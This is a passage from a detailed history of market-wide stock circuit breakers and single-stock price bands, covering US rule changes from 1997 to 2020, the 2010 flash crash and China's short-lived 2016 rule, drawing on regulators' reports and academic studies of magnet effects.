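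These numbers are evidence against the hope that a halt brings in buyers. The damage was limited, though, because traders mostly cancelled buy orders far below current prices and placed new ones closer. Goldstein and Kavajecz also warned that some traders may not have known they could enter orders while trading was stopped, so an absence of orders during the first halt ever could reflect fear or confusion. The market was still orderly at 2:36, so the episode cannot show whether buyers would come forward during a halt in a real collapse.

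The big drop in limit orders came on Tuesday, because many expire at the end of the day and traders did not replace the ones that had lapsed on Monday. The gap between the best buy and sell limit orders averaged $2.90 per share, up from 75 cents on Monday. The quoted spread still stayed at about 25 cents, because people on the trading floor offered to buy and sell at prices inside that gap. The specialists, the floor traders whom the NYSE required to keep an orderly market in each stock, probably deserve much of the credit, although the data did not separate their offers from those of other floor brokers. The shortage of sell orders may help explain why prices rose so quickly once buying began.

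It is unclear whether the early close caused Tuesday's shortage. Limit-order traders might have stayed away after any 7 percent fall, or they might have feared another halt. Goldstein and Kavajecz said they could not distinguish these explanations with their data.

They also tested the first trigger for a magnet effect, using a better comparison than the SEC staff had. They compared three half-hour periods from the same afternoon: one when the Dow was well short of the trigger, one that ended with the near miss at 1:59, and one that ended with the halt. In the last nine minutes of the two later periods, but not of the first, traders cancelled unusually large buy orders. Market orders to sell also became more frequent near the trigger, but a comparable burst had occurred earlier, when the trigger was still some way off. The cancellations are some of the best evidence from that day for a magnet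 effect at the first trigger. The test left out the second trigger, where traders had felt the strongest pull, because the first halt had already changed the conditions.

### The rule of April 1998

Regulators and exchanges met on November 21, 1997, and broadly agreed to replace the fixed point thresholds with percentages. In the meantime they loosened the old rule. From February 1998, a 350-point fall at 3:00 p.m. or later would not halt trading, and a 550-point fall between 2:00 and 3:00 would halt it for only 30 minutes. But a 550-point fall after 3:00 would still bring a one-hour halt, so an exact repeat of October 27 would have closed the market early again.

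The permanent changes took effect on April 15, 1998. They added a third tier and made the length of a halt depend on the time of day.

| Fall in the Dow | Time reached | Halt |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | Before 2:00 p.m. | One hour |
| | 2:00 to 2:30 p.m. | 30 minutes |
| | 2:30 p.m. or later | None |
| 20 percent | Before 1:00 p.m. | Two hours |
| | 1:00 to 2:00 p.m. | One hour |
| | 2:00 p.m. or later | Rest of the day |
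| 30 percent | Any time | Rest of the day |

The first halt led directly to the higher triggers. In its announcement, the SEC (1998) said halts should come only in "a severe one day decline of historic proportions". The Dow had not fallen 10 percent in a day since October 19, 1987, and the exchanges had since gained far more computing capacity. According to the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, the NYSE could now handle five times the volume of October 1987.

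Percentages were meant to keep the triggers from shrinking again relative to the market as stocks rose. At the start of each quarter, the NYSE would convert them into points, using the Dow's average close in the previous month. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Approves New ‘Circuit Breakers’ for Stock Trading* put the first set at about 900, 1,800 and 2,700 points. The points stayed fixed within each quarter, so the true percentages could still drift a little between resets.

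The time-of-day rules were meant to protect the close. Any halt that allowed trading to resume that day would end by 3:00 p.m., leaving at least an hour of trading. A fall of 10 or 20 percent at 1:59, for example, would halt the market until 2:59. Traders could then close out their positions, funds would have proper closing prices, and nobody would need to rush to sell for fear that a 10 percent fall might end trading for the day. At a Senate hearing in January 1998, the regulators and most of the senators had said they wanted markets to stay open whenever possible.

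The exchanges made an exception for the largest falls. The market would close early after a drop of 30 percent, or of 20 percent after 2:00 p.m., although traders had objected most to the early close in October. The regulators reasoned that a 30 percent fall might overwhelm markets so much that they could not function in practice, with or without a rule. Several of the traders' complaints had been about closing after a fall of only 7 percent, and some traders had told the SEC staff that closing late in the day might be appropriate after a fall of 20 percent.

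The new rule also let stocks in New York fall further in a day than futures in Chicago. Stocks could fall by up to 30 percent if the drop came early enough, while CME limited the daily fall in S&P 500 futures to 20 percent. CME would also use the 20 percent limit to calculate the daily payments between winners and losers, even if stocks had fallen further. The regulators urged CME to reconsider that cap on payments, but they approved both sets of rules as similar enough to work together.

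## The 2010 flash crash and the move to 7, 13 and 20 percent

The triggers of 10, 20 and 30 percent that US exchanges adopted in April 1998 stayed in force for 15 years and never halted trading. They lost support after the flash crash on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, when the Dow fell more than 9 percent below its previous close and began to recover within minutes. Some stocks traded for a penny during the crash.

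### Twenty minutes in May

On May 6, 2010, investors were already worried that Greece might not pay its debts, and stock prices drifted down through the day. *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by CFTC and SEC staff, describes a bad but unremarkable session until about 2:40 p.m. The main stock indexes then lost more than 5 percent in five minutes and gained more than 5 percent in the next ten.

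| Time | Dow | Fall since Wednesday's close |
|---|---|---|
| 2:00 p.m. | 10,712 | 1.4 percent |
| Between 2:45 and 2:47 p.m. | 9,873 | 9.2 percent |
| 2:50 p.m. | 10,232 | 5.9 percent |
| 4:00 p.m. | 10,520 | 3.2 percent |

A very large sale of S&P 500 futures helped start the plunge. In *Crash Cart* (2010), a statement on the regulators' final report, CFTC member Bart Chilton said buyers were already scarce when one firm used an automated program to sell 75,000 contracts worth more than $4 billion. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that the press had widely named the seller as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas, although the regulators did not name it. Waddell said it was one of perhaps 250 investors trading the contract that day and had not meant to disrupt the market.

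This seller is only part of the explanation. In the staffs' early figures, it accounted for about 9 percent of the volume while it was active, and it had made trades of similar size before. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, it had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Sellers of its type, who meant to hold their positions rather than trade in and out, had together sold about 80,000, while buyers of the same type had bought only about 50,000. The program also kept selling until 2:51, several minutes after prices had started to rise.

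The futures price stopped falling at 2:45:28, when CME's computers paused trading for five seconds. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level and trigger another. CME's system checks for such chains and pauses trading in the contract if the waiting orders would move the price by more than six points. CME Group told Congress that futures had just dropped 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of only 1,100 contracts. The gap between the best buying and selling prices had widened from a quarter of a point to 6.5 points. When trading resumed, the gap was back to a quarter of a point, and the price then rose by more than 40 points.

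CME Group (2010) credited the stop with the whole recovery, saying it gave traders time to enter new orders. The timing fits, since futures hit their low at that moment. But CME was defending its own system, and nobody knows what prices would have done without the five-second stop. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee (2011), a panel of former regulators, finance executives and economists, agreed that the stop had worked but doubted that five seconds would be enough if real news were driving prices down. Many trading firms had shut off their programs that afternoon until senior staff could check them, which takes much longer than five seconds, so the panel suggested a longer stop as a backup.

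The stop covered only futures, and many individual stocks hit their worst prices after it. At 2:47, Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the Dow, traded 36 percent below its 2:40 price. About 200 securities briefly lost almost all their value because of a practice called stub quoting. Market makers had to offer both to buy and to sell all day, but those that wanted to withdraw could satisfy the rule by offering to buy at a penny, a price they never expected anyone to accept. Once the serious buyers had gone, orders to sell at any price were filled at these stub quotes.

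Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 11,000 trades took place at least 90 percent below the 2:40 price. Sellers in those trades sold 3.6 million shares for about $558,000, or 16 cents a share. The exchanges later cancelled trades in securities that had fallen 60 percent or more. About 70 percent of these securities were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of investments and trade like a single stock. But 86 percent of all securities never fell as much as 10 percent below their 2:40 price.

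As in 1987 and 1989, the exchanges did not act together. The NYSE had a system that slowed trading in a stock whose price moved too fast, but other exchanges kept trading it at full speed. Some traders told the regulators' staffs that this had made prices worse, because orders went to exchanges with fewer buyers. Others thought the delay had brought buyers to the NYSE. Two exchanges also stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, under a rule that let them bypass any exchange that repeatedly took more than a second to respond.

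### Why the market-wide rule did not halt trading

The Dow did not fall far enough. Ten percent of Wednesday's close was 1,087 points, and at its lowest the Dow was down 995.

A further fall of 92 points would not have halted trading, because the 1998 rule switched off Level 1 at 2:30 p.m. so that the market could close normally. By 2:45, only a 20 percent fall could have triggered a halt, which would have closed the market for the day.

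IEX described a consensus that a halt on May 6 would have been better, and today's rule would have caused one. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 traded 8.5 percent below its previous close, past the current Level 1 trigger of 7 percent, so trading would have stopped at around 2:45 and resumed at around 3:00. The halt would have prevented many of the penny trades, since sellers were still hitting stub quotes between 2:50 and 2:55.

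The case is weaker for the market as a whole. The halt would have started within a minute or two of the turn in prices, and the indexes recovered without it. The plunge itself was a little over 5 percent, and it took the index past the 7 percent Level 1 threshold only because prices had already slipped that day. The flash crash was most unusual for its speed, which a rule based on the fall since the previous close does not measure.

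### The redesign of 2012

The advisory committee reported in February 2011, and the exchanges and FINRA filed a new rule on September 27 of that year. In December the SEC opened formal proceedings on whether to reject the rule, but it approved it as a trial on May 31, 2012. The SEC had set a start date of February 4, 2013, but the rule took effect in April. The table compares it with the three main earlier versions.

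| In force from | Reference value | Triggers | Length of halt | Late in the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points (at first 12 and 19 percent) | One hour; two hours | Shortened reopening to produce closing prices |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points (5.4 and 8.5 percent by the exchanges' estimate) | 30 minutes; one hour | No exception, so a late halt could close the market |
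| April 1998 | Dow | 10, 20 and 30 percent, converted to points each quarter | Up to one hour; up to two hours; rest of the day | No Level 1 halt from 2:30 p.m.; Level 2 closed the market from 2:00 p.m. |
| April 2013 | S&P 500 | 7, 13 and 20 percent, recalculated daily | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day | No Level 1 or Level 2 halt from 3:25 p.m. |

The exchanges chose the S&P 500 over the Dow because 500 companies represent the market better than 30. A wild price in one stock can also move the Dow a good deal, and on May 6 four of its 30 members traded more than 10 percent below their 2:40 prices. The advisory committee favored the S&P 500 because the most heavily traded index futures and the largest index fund both follow it, so halts would be easier to coordinate if the rule for stocks used the same index.

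Daily recalculation kept the triggers at fixed percentages, whereas the old rule had converted percentages into points only once a quarter. If the Dow averaged 10,000 in the month before a quarter began, the first trigger was a fall of 1,000 points for that whole quarter. If the Dow then sank to 8,000, those 1,000 points equaled a fall of 12.5 percent, so the rule became less sensitive as the market fell.

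For years CME used a similar quarterly method to set a 5 percent limit on S&P 500 futures. The CFTC and SEC staffs found that the main contract fell by 5 percent or more on six days from 1998 through 2007, but futures hit the limit on only two days. The staffs thought the quarterly calculation might explain the difference. CME still told the SEC that it would prefer to update the stock triggers weekly rather than daily.

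The shorter halts reflected faster trading. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee noted that the original lengths were based partly on how long the NYSE had needed to reopen its stocks by hand. It suggested an initial halt of as little as ten minutes and worried that a long one might add to traders' uncertainty. The exchanges settled on 15 minutes, which they considered long enough for people to assess a serious fall and enter orders. When the SEC asked whether the NYSE and other primary exchanges should get 30 minutes to reopen stocks after a Level 2 halt, CME answered that every halt should be as short as the exchanges could manage.

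Shorter halts also made a later cutoff possible. Under the old rule, a Level 1 decline could not halt trading in the last 90 minutes of the day, which included the whole of the flash crash. The new rule would shorten that period to 35 minutes. The exchanges also reduced the number of periods in the day with different consequences from six (SEC, 2011) to two.

The 3:25 p.m. cutoff drew the most objections. *Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2012), the SEC's approval order, reports that CME, SIFMA and a hedge fund association all wanted a 13 percent fall after that time to close the market for the day. Otherwise, they argued, prices could fall almost 20 percent in the last half hour without triggering a halt. The exchanges replied that a 15-minute halt so late would disrupt the close. That reply does not fully answer the objection, because the critics were asking for an early close rather than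 a short halt.

The SEC argued more convincingly that the old rule had also required a 20 percent fall to halt trading late in the day, so investors were losing no protection. It promised to revisit the question during the trial. Regulators had to choose between two dangers they had already seen. In 1997 traders had rushed to sell before an early close, and in 2010 prices had collapsed while the first tier was switched off.

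Commenters also disagreed about what should happen after Level 3. SIFMA and James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, wanted some kind of closing process, so that options traders could unwind their positions and mutual funds could value their shares. CME thought an auction in such conditions might cause even more disruption. The SEC left this question for the trial as well.

### Where the percentages came from

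The main argument for lower triggers was that the old ones had not halted trading on May 6. The exchanges wanted "somewhat lower" percentages to make the rule more meaningful. The advisory committee had asked regulators to reconsider the 10, 20 and 30 percent triggers, but did not recommend replacements. It wanted regulators to look first at how high-speed trading and the new rules for single stocks might change how large a fall should trigger a halt.

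The SEC's approval order gives one statistic on the choice of thresholds. Since 1962, the market had fallen far enough to reach the new Level 1 on 13 occasions, or about once every four years. The SEC concluded that halts would become more frequent but remain rare. That frequency doesn't show whether markets tend to stop working at 7 percent rather than at 6 or 9. A study of that question would have had few cases. Prices fell about 7 percent in October 1997 in what most traders considered an orderly market, while in May 2010 trading broke down in some stocks but not in most.

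Nine years later, the MWCB Working Group said that the industry had found the 1997 triggers too low and the 1998 triggers too high, and so chose "in effect, to split the difference". The triggers that halted trading in October 1997 equaled falls of 4.5 and 7.1 percent, while Levels 1 and 2 in the 1998 rule were 10 and 20 percent. The midpoints are about 7.3 and 13.6 percent, close to the present Levels 1 and 2. Level 3 has no such midpoint because the 1997 rule had only two tiers. Its 20 percent trigger matches the old Level 2, which already closed the market if prices reached it after 2:00 p.m.

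The working group compared the history of the triggers to a pendulum swinging between wide and narrow settings. That makes the process sound more deliberate than it was, since the triggers had narrowed by accident before 1997. The industry therefore compromised between a wide setting and a narrow one that was largely the result of neglect.

A compromise can still be reasonable. In 1997 a 7 percent fall closed the market early, but now it halts trading for only 15 minutes. When unnecessary halts do less harm, it makes sense to accept more of them to catch more real emergencies. The SEC made a similar argument when it said the new halts would be more frequent but less disruptive. This supports a trigger below 10 percent, but it doesn't show that 7 is the right one.

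Angel would have kept Level 1 at 10 percent and added a trigger based on how fast prices fell. An SEC advisory subcommittee also favored 10 percent in 2016. The SEC asked for evidence during the trial, but there was very little because the S&P 500 never fell as much as 6 percent below its previous close from April 2013 until March 2020.

### Price bands for single stocks

The flash crash had done its worst damage in individual stocks, and regulators dealt with those first. From June 2010, exchanges halted any S&P 500 stock for at least five minutes if it moved 10 percent or more within five minutes. They extended the rule to about 1,000 large stocks and some exchange-traded funds in September, and to all listed stocks a year after it began. The SEC also effectively banned stub quotes and approved clearer rules on which trades exchanges would cancel. The advisory committee thought some traders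 had withdrawn on May 6 because they were unsure which trades would be canceled. A firm that buys in a crash can lose money if only some of its trades stand.

The single-stock halts started only after a trade had taken place at an extreme price, so a single typing error could stop trading in a healthy stock. They also lasted the full five minutes even if buyers came back at once. Limit up-limit down, which the SEC approved on the same day as the new market-wide rule, was designed to fix both problems. It forbids trades outside a price band and stops trading only if prices stay at the edge of the band.

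According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, the bands extend 5, 10 or 20 percent above and below a stock's recent average price, depending mainly on the stock's price. For the cheapest stocks, they extend 75 percent or 15 cents, whichever is less. The bands originally doubled in width near the open and the close, when prices normally fluctuate more. In February 2020 the exchanges ended the doubling for some securities.

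In the 2010 flash crash, Procter & Gamble traded at about $61.65 at 2:40 p.m. and at $39.37 seven minutes later. With a 5 percent band around $61.65, no trade could have happened below about $58.57, and an order to sell at any price would have had to wait there. If buyers had appeared within 15 seconds, trading would have continued without a pause. Otherwise the stock would have had a five-minute pause and a reopening auction. The band would have moved down as the average fell, so the stock could still have lost 36 percent, but only over a much longer time and with several chances for buyers to respond.

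On April 8, 2013, the exchanges introduced the bands for selected funds and for stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, an index of large US companies. The remaining stocks were due to follow from October 8.

Adding single-stock bands beneath the market-wide rule created a new problem, because halts in individual stocks can make the index inaccurate. If dozens of S&P 500 companies stop trading at different times, the index still includes their last prices from before the halts. In a steep fall those prices are too high, so the index understates the loss and may show a 7 percent drop late or not at all. Old prices distorted the indexes in the same way on the Monday of the 1987 crash. CME warned the SEC that traders might not be able to tell the market's true level in a broad fall.

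SIFMA proposed an extra trigger to deal with this, which would halt the whole market when 25 of the S&P 500's stocks, accounting for at least 10 percent of the index's value, had stopped trading or were stuck at the bottom of their bands. The exchanges wanted to see the bands in use before choosing such numbers. The SEC agreed to wait, and asked commenters how to weigh the benefit of an extra trigger against the added complexity and the risk of unnecessary halts.

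### August 24, 2015

The bands had their first big test on August 24, 2015, when prices dropped sharply at the open. They triggered more than a thousand limit up-limit down pauses that day. There was no market-wide halt because the S&P 500 stayed less than 6 percent below its previous close, and Level 1 requires a 7 percent drop.

Both rules worked as written. Exchanges halted individual securities whose prices were moving too fast and kept the rest of the market open. But a thousand separate halts are hard to reconcile with the original aim of replacing scattered, unplanned halts with one orderly halt for everyone. These halts were an improvement on 1987 because they followed a published rule and had a fixed minimum length. Even so, a trader holding a large basket of stocks or funds could again find that some were trading and others were not, and anyone trying to price an exchange-traded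 fund from its holdings had the same problem.

The day did not settle the argument over SIFMA's extra trigger. A thousand pauses can include repeated pauses in the same security, pauses in stocks outside the S&P 500, and pauses after a sudden rise. SIFMA's test would have counted only S&P 500 stocks that had stopped trading or were stuck at their lower limit at the same moment. To judge whether the whole market should have halted, regulators would need to know how many large companies' stocks were not trading at once, and how far the index would have fallen if all of them had been.

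## China's two-tier rule of January 2016

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on January 1, 2016, and suspended it after four trading days. The rule closed the stock market early on two of those days. The tier of the present US rule that closes the market has never been triggered, so China offers rare evidence of what traders do when they expect a market to close. However, the evidence comes from less than one week in a market very different from the US one.

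### A rule made after a crash

The rule was based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index rose or fell 5 percent from its previous close, trading in stocks and index futures halted for 15 minutes. A move of 7 percent closed the markets for the day.

Chinese stocks trade from 9:30 to 11:30 a.m. and from 1:00 to 3:00 p.m. From 2:45 p.m., a 5 percent move was enough to end the day's trading. Large swings near the close were common in China, and regulators wanted to keep panic from spreading, according to Wen Hui Bao (2015), a Shanghai newspaper. US exchanges had done the opposite in 2012, switching off their two lower tiers late in the day.

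China already had price limits that generally kept single stocks from rising or falling more than 10 percent in a day, and the new rule left them in place. An index cannot fall by a larger percentage than its worst-performing stock, so the CSI 300 could not lose more than about 10 percent in a day and could never have reached a trigger like the US Level 2, at 13 percent. Both Chinese triggers had to be below 10 percent, and regulators set them two percentage points apart.

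Regulators introduced the rule in response to the boom and crash of 2015. According to an official account printed in Wen Hui Bao (2015) that September, borrowed money helped lift the Shanghai Composite Index from 2,033 in July 2014 to 5,178 on June 12, 2015. When prices fell, some investment products hit preset loss limits that forced them to sell, and stocks and futures dragged each other down, much as in 1987. The CSI 300 lost 45 percent from June to August, according to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* (Jian, Zhu and colleagues, 2020). Regulators hoped a halt would give investors, especially small ones, time to cool off. They also wanted to restrain computerized trading and leave time to deal with technical failures.

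The exchanges published a draft on September 7 with a first halt of 30 minutes. Investors generally thought this too long, and the final version cut it to 15. Yan (2015), who taught finance in Hong Kong, reported in a newspaper column another objection, that closing the market at 7 percent would in effect shrink the 10 percent limit on single stocks to 7. Some market professionals saw little need for a circuit breaker on top of the existing price limits, and proposed loosening or abolishing those limits. The regulators replied that a price limit restrains one stock, while a circuit breaker stops the whole market.

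### January 4 and January 7

The table compares the two days on which the rule halted trading.

| | Monday, January 4 | Thursday, January 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Index down 5 percent | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Trading time before the first halt | 2 hours 12 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Trading resumes | 1:27 p.m. | 9:57 a.m. |
| Index down 7 percent, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | About 9:59 a.m. |
| Trading time between the halts | Less than 7 minutes | About 2 minutes |

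January 4 was the first trading day under the rule, and the market closed almost an hour and a half early. Before trading opened the next day, the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) defended the rule. In answers reprinted in Science and Technology Daily's *证监会发声明回应大股东减持、熔断机制* (2016), its spokesman said that the halt had done some good as a cooling-off period and that the market needed time to adapt.

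He also tried to calm fears about the end of a six-month ban on share sales by anyone who owned more than 5 percent of a company. The ban was due to end on Friday, January 8, and according to a rumor, large shareholders would then sell more than a trillion yuan of shares. He called this unrealistic. About 60 percent of such sales in recent years had gone through block trades and private agreements, and sales on the open market had come to only about 0.7 percent of the value of all tradable shares.

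On Thursday the CSI 300 opened 1.66 percent down and never rose above that level, Tang (2016) reported in Wen Hui Bao. When the market closed, stocks had traded for about 15 minutes in total, and nearly 2,000 were at their individual lower price limits.

The halts also took effect slightly late, and some trades went through during the delay. The Shanghai exchange explained that the index combined prices from two exchanges, and that it took time to compute the index, send it out and stop the trading systems. When the first halt took effect on Thursday, the index was already down 5.38 percent, so a further fall of only about 1.6 percentage points would close the market.

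Late that evening the CSRC suspended the rule. Its spokesman said the rule was not the main reason for the slump but had done more harm than good, according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). The commission acknowledged a magnet effect, as Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker* reported.

The Shanghai Composite rose 1.97 percent on Friday, according to *Regulator to manage IPO pace* (Li, 2016). The suspension may have helped, but on Thursday the CSRC had also published new limits on sales by large shareholders, the other big worry of the week.

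### Studies of the price data

Jian and colleagues looked for a magnet effect by testing whether futures on the CSI 300 and two other indexes behaved differently as the CSI 300 approached the 5 percent trigger. Their data covered 2,700 one-minute intervals from the last ten trading days of 2015 and 624 from the four days under the rule.

Even when the CSI 300 index was within one percentage point of the trigger, the price of CSI 300 futures was about as likely to rise as to fall in the next minute, and ordinary volatility hardly changed. But price jumps, meaning sudden moves too large to fit the volatility of the previous hour, became more common as the index approached the trigger. For each percentage point closer, the chance of a jump in a given minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points, which is a large increase given that the average chance was only 1.6 percent.

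Trading volume also rose near the trigger, while the number of orders waiting at the best prices stayed about the same. This suggests that some traders were hurrying to trade, but not that others were withdrawing their offers. Goldstein and Kavajecz, by contrast, found that traders in New York canceled large buy orders in 1997.

A steep fall might produce jumps even without a circuit breaker. To check, Jian and colleagues repeated the test on five trading days in June 2015, when no circuit breaker was in force and the index fell more than 5 percent on two of the days. The distance to an imaginary trigger at 5 percent had no statistically significant effect on jumps.

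This check is weaker than it sounds because the CSI 300 futures had only ten jumps under the rule, and the statistical model used 15 variables to explain them. The estimated effect in June 2015 was in the same direction and a little under half as large, but both estimates are so imprecise that the difference could easily be chance. For futures on another index, the SSE 50, the estimated effect was larger in June 2015 than under the rule. The study also excluded all trading after the first halt, so it did not test the period when prices fell fastest.

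In *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits*, Wong, Kong and Li (2020) studied short-interval returns on market indexes and single stocks. They found that the index trigger had a magnet effect and also strengthened the pull of the price limits on single stocks. By one measure, the pull of a stock's limit grew six-fold when the index came within 3 percent of the trigger.

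That figure concerns the upper limit, so it doesn't measure panic selling. It comes from a small group of stocks that rose as far as they were allowed to while the rest of the market collapsed. Their buyers may have hurried for the same reason as sellers of other stocks: a market-wide halt would stop them from trading.

The index trigger may not fully explain this interaction either. *The Applicability of Chinese Circuit Breaker*, a Chinese study of 2015 data, found no magnet effect from the single-stock limits in general, but found that a falling index strengthened their pull, especially on large companies. China had no circuit breaker in 2015, so a falling market can apparently have this effect without one. The study recommended trying a circuit breaker that applied only to falls.

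*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined how the halts' effects spread between A-shares, which trade in yuan, and B-shares, which trade in foreign currency. It found that the halts delayed price discovery, the process by which trading brings prices into line with news, and contributed to more volatility and speculation. Some delay is unavoidable, because a closed market cannot produce new prices. The added volatility would be a more serious fault, but the effect of two days of halts is hard to separate from the turmoil that caused them.

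### Why the market closed twice

Bad news probably explains much of the fall. After the first closure, Yin, a Shanghai investment manager, pointed to tension in the Middle East and a weaker yuan in the blog post *外媒问我支持不支持熔断?*. Yin thought the circuit breaker and the end of the sales ban had served as excuses to sell. Jian and colleagues disagreed, writing that there was no major economic news in those four days.

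Share prices in Hong Kong, where the mainland rule did not apply, support Yin. They fell 7 percent from the start of the year to January 7, while prices fell 12 percent in Shanghai and 15 percent in Shenzhen, according to BOFIT (2016), a research institute at the Bank of Finland. The comparison is rough because panic on the mainland may have spread to Hong Kong, but it suggests that mainland prices would have dropped a good deal even without the rule.

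News does not easily explain why the fall sped up after the halt. On January 4 the index took more than two hours of trading to lose 5 percent, then lost another 2 percent in less than seven minutes, at least seven times the earlier pace. Sell orders that had built up during the halt could explain part of the acceleration. But prices also plunged toward the trigger for closing the market on January 7, and in New York in October 1997.

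Analysts told Fortune that the triggers were too low and too close together. The first trigger was low for such a volatile market, since the CSI 300 had fallen more than 5 percent twice within a week in June 2015. Past prices may understate how often the trigger would be reached once the rule was in place. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017), investors with borrowed money cut their holdings early for fear of a closure, so prices reach the trigger more often than they would without the rule. US exchanges later considered lowering Level 1 to 5 percent, but the MWCB Working Group rejected the idea because earlier US triggers had been too low.

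A low first trigger alone, however, would only have caused frequent 15-minute halts. The second tier did more harm, probably because it was so close to the first and closed the market. Once the index was down 5 percent, traders knew that a small further fall would end trading for the day, so anyone who needed cash had a strong reason to sell at once. They would have had less reason to hurry if the gap had been wider, or if the 7 percent trigger had brought another short halt and let them sell later that day.

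China tried neither alternative, so we can't tell from its two closures which would have helped more. A much wider gap would also have required looser price limits on individual stocks. Those limits were already preventing investors from selling on January 7, when nearly 2,000 stocks had fallen as far as the limits allowed.

Some critics blamed the investors. Chen Xingyu, an analyst at Phillip Securities, told AFP that China should not have used a mature market's tool when most of its investors were individuals who panic easily, according to DW. CFA Institute's *China's Circuit Breaker* (2016) describes a similar argument, that people kept from selling grow more fearful and sell more when trading resumes. Such fear may have made matters worse, but it isn't needed to explain the rush, since professional traders in New York had reported much the same pressure before the early close in 1997.

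### The US proposal to return to 10 percent

In August 2016 a subcommittee of the SEC's advisory committee on market structure proposed raising the Level 1 trigger from 7 percent to about 10 percent, mainly because of the turbulent opening of August 24, 2015, rather than events in China. The subcommittee's chairman, Eric Noll, said that the S&P 500 would have reached the 7 percent trigger that morning if all its stocks had been open (SEC transcript, *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee*, 2016). Almost everyone the subcommittee consulted was glad that there had been no halt, and Noll took this as a sign that the trigger was too tight.

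James Angel, the finance professor who had opposed the 7 percent trigger from the start, discussed China in his testimony. He argued that uncertainty about whether a market will stay open adds to the stress on it, and that in China the prospect of a closure had done more harm than good. He also said that no serious economic analysis had gone into the choice of 7 percent. He wanted the rule to measure falls from the day's opening price, so that bad overnight news could not halt a market that had just opened.

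Angel's point about closures applies better to Level 3 than to Level 1. The Chinese market closed for the day after falling two percentage points past its first trigger, while the S&P 500 would have to fall another 13 percentage points after a Level 1 halt before the US market did the same.

According to a meeting summary from FindKnowDo (2016), Jamil Nazarali of the trading firm Citadel Securities said the retail community strongly supported the change, while Joseph Mecane of Barclays asked whether the subcommittee was comfortable with it. The Managed Funds Association, a hedge fund group, also supported a review of the trigger in its *Recommendations on Issues of Market Quality* (2016) and worried that a 7 percent trigger could add to selling pressure.

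BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, by contrast thought a halt on August 24 might have steadied prices and suggested that the industry consider more frequent halts, according to Bloomberg's *Wall Street Can't Agree on When to Halt the U.S. Stock Market* (2016). Nicholas Brady, whose panel had called for the first US circuit breaker, said China should widen its band. The SEC did not adopt the US proposal, and Level 1 was still at 7 percent when stocks plunged in March 2020.

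## The four US halts of March 2020

The circuit breaker halted US stock trading four times between March 9 and March 18, 2020, after more than 22 years without a halt. Each time, the S&P 500 had fallen 7 percent, the Level 1 threshold, and trading stopped for 15 minutes. The SEC had estimated that falls this large occur about once every four years, but these four came within eight trading days.

The times and prices in the table come from the MWCB Working Group. Every percentage is a fall from the previous day's close.

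| Date | Level 1 reached | News behind the fall | Low after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | Covid-19 deaths in Italy; collapse in oil prices | 8.01 percent | 7.6 percent |
| Thursday, March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | Health authorities had declared a pandemic | 9.58 percent | 9.5 percent |
| Monday, March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | Shutdowns spreading across the US economy | 12.18 percent | 12 percent |
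| Wednesday, March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | No single event; many kinds of assets fell together | 9.83 percent | 5.2 percent |

Stock prices had been swinging for two weeks before the first halt. The S&P 500 moved by an average of 0.7 percent a day in the first three weeks of February, and by 3.3 percent a day in the first week of March. Over the following weekend the news about the virus got worse, and Saudi Arabia announced plans to pump more oil, which sent the price of Brent crude down by as much as 30 percent.

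The index fell further after every halt, though it took different paths. On March 9 it first narrowed its loss to 5.5 percent, then fell again. On March 16 stocks reopened at lower prices and rose for part of the day. On March 18 the index kept falling until it was down almost 10 percent, then rallied and closed well above its level at the halt. The days between the halts were almost as volatile. The index fell as much as 6.07 percent on March 11, just short of the 7 percent trigger, and rose 9.3 percent on March 13.

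On March 16 the index came within 0.82 percentage points of Level 2, closer than on any other day under the present rule. It started falling again in the last 35 minutes of trading, after President Trump said the virus might not be under control until July or August. Levels 1 and 2 don't apply during that period, which begins at 3:25 p.m. The index closed only about 0.2 points above its low, so the low probably came after 3:25, when a further drop past 13 percent would not have halted trading. Critics of the cutoff had warned of this in 2012.

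### How the halts ran

On each of the four days, the NYSE opened its conference call before the index had fallen 7 percent and kept the line open until every stock was trading again. Staff from the other exchanges, the main clearinghouses and both federal regulators could follow events together instead of relying on rumors, as people had in 1987.

All of the more than 9,000 listed stocks and funds stopped trading on time, but CME halted its futures by hand about a minute after each trigger. Traders bought and sold about 4,400 contracts in those gaps. Options exchanges reported about 5,000 trades after the halts began and later cancelled them, while CME let its late trades stand. A trader who bought options and hedged them with futures in that minute could therefore have lost the options and kept the futures. There were few late trades, but the Working Group recommended that all markets keep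 them to a minimum.

On March 16 the S&P 500 fell past the 7 percent trigger one second after the open, when most of its stocks had not yet completed an opening auction on their primary exchange. The index probably fell that quickly because S&P Dow Jones Indices had changed how it calculates it. After August 24, 2015, when many stocks opened late, the company began to use consolidated prices, which include trades on other exchanges. Under the old method, stocks that had not opened on their primary exchange would have counted at Friday's closing prices, which might have kept the index too high for longer and delayed the halt.

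The exchanges differed in how they handled orders during a halt. Three of Cboe's four stock exchanges took new orders in every stock throughout. The fourth, BZX, refused new orders in the securities it listed until five minutes before the halt was due to end. Trading firms reported some confusion over such differences at first, but less after the first halt.

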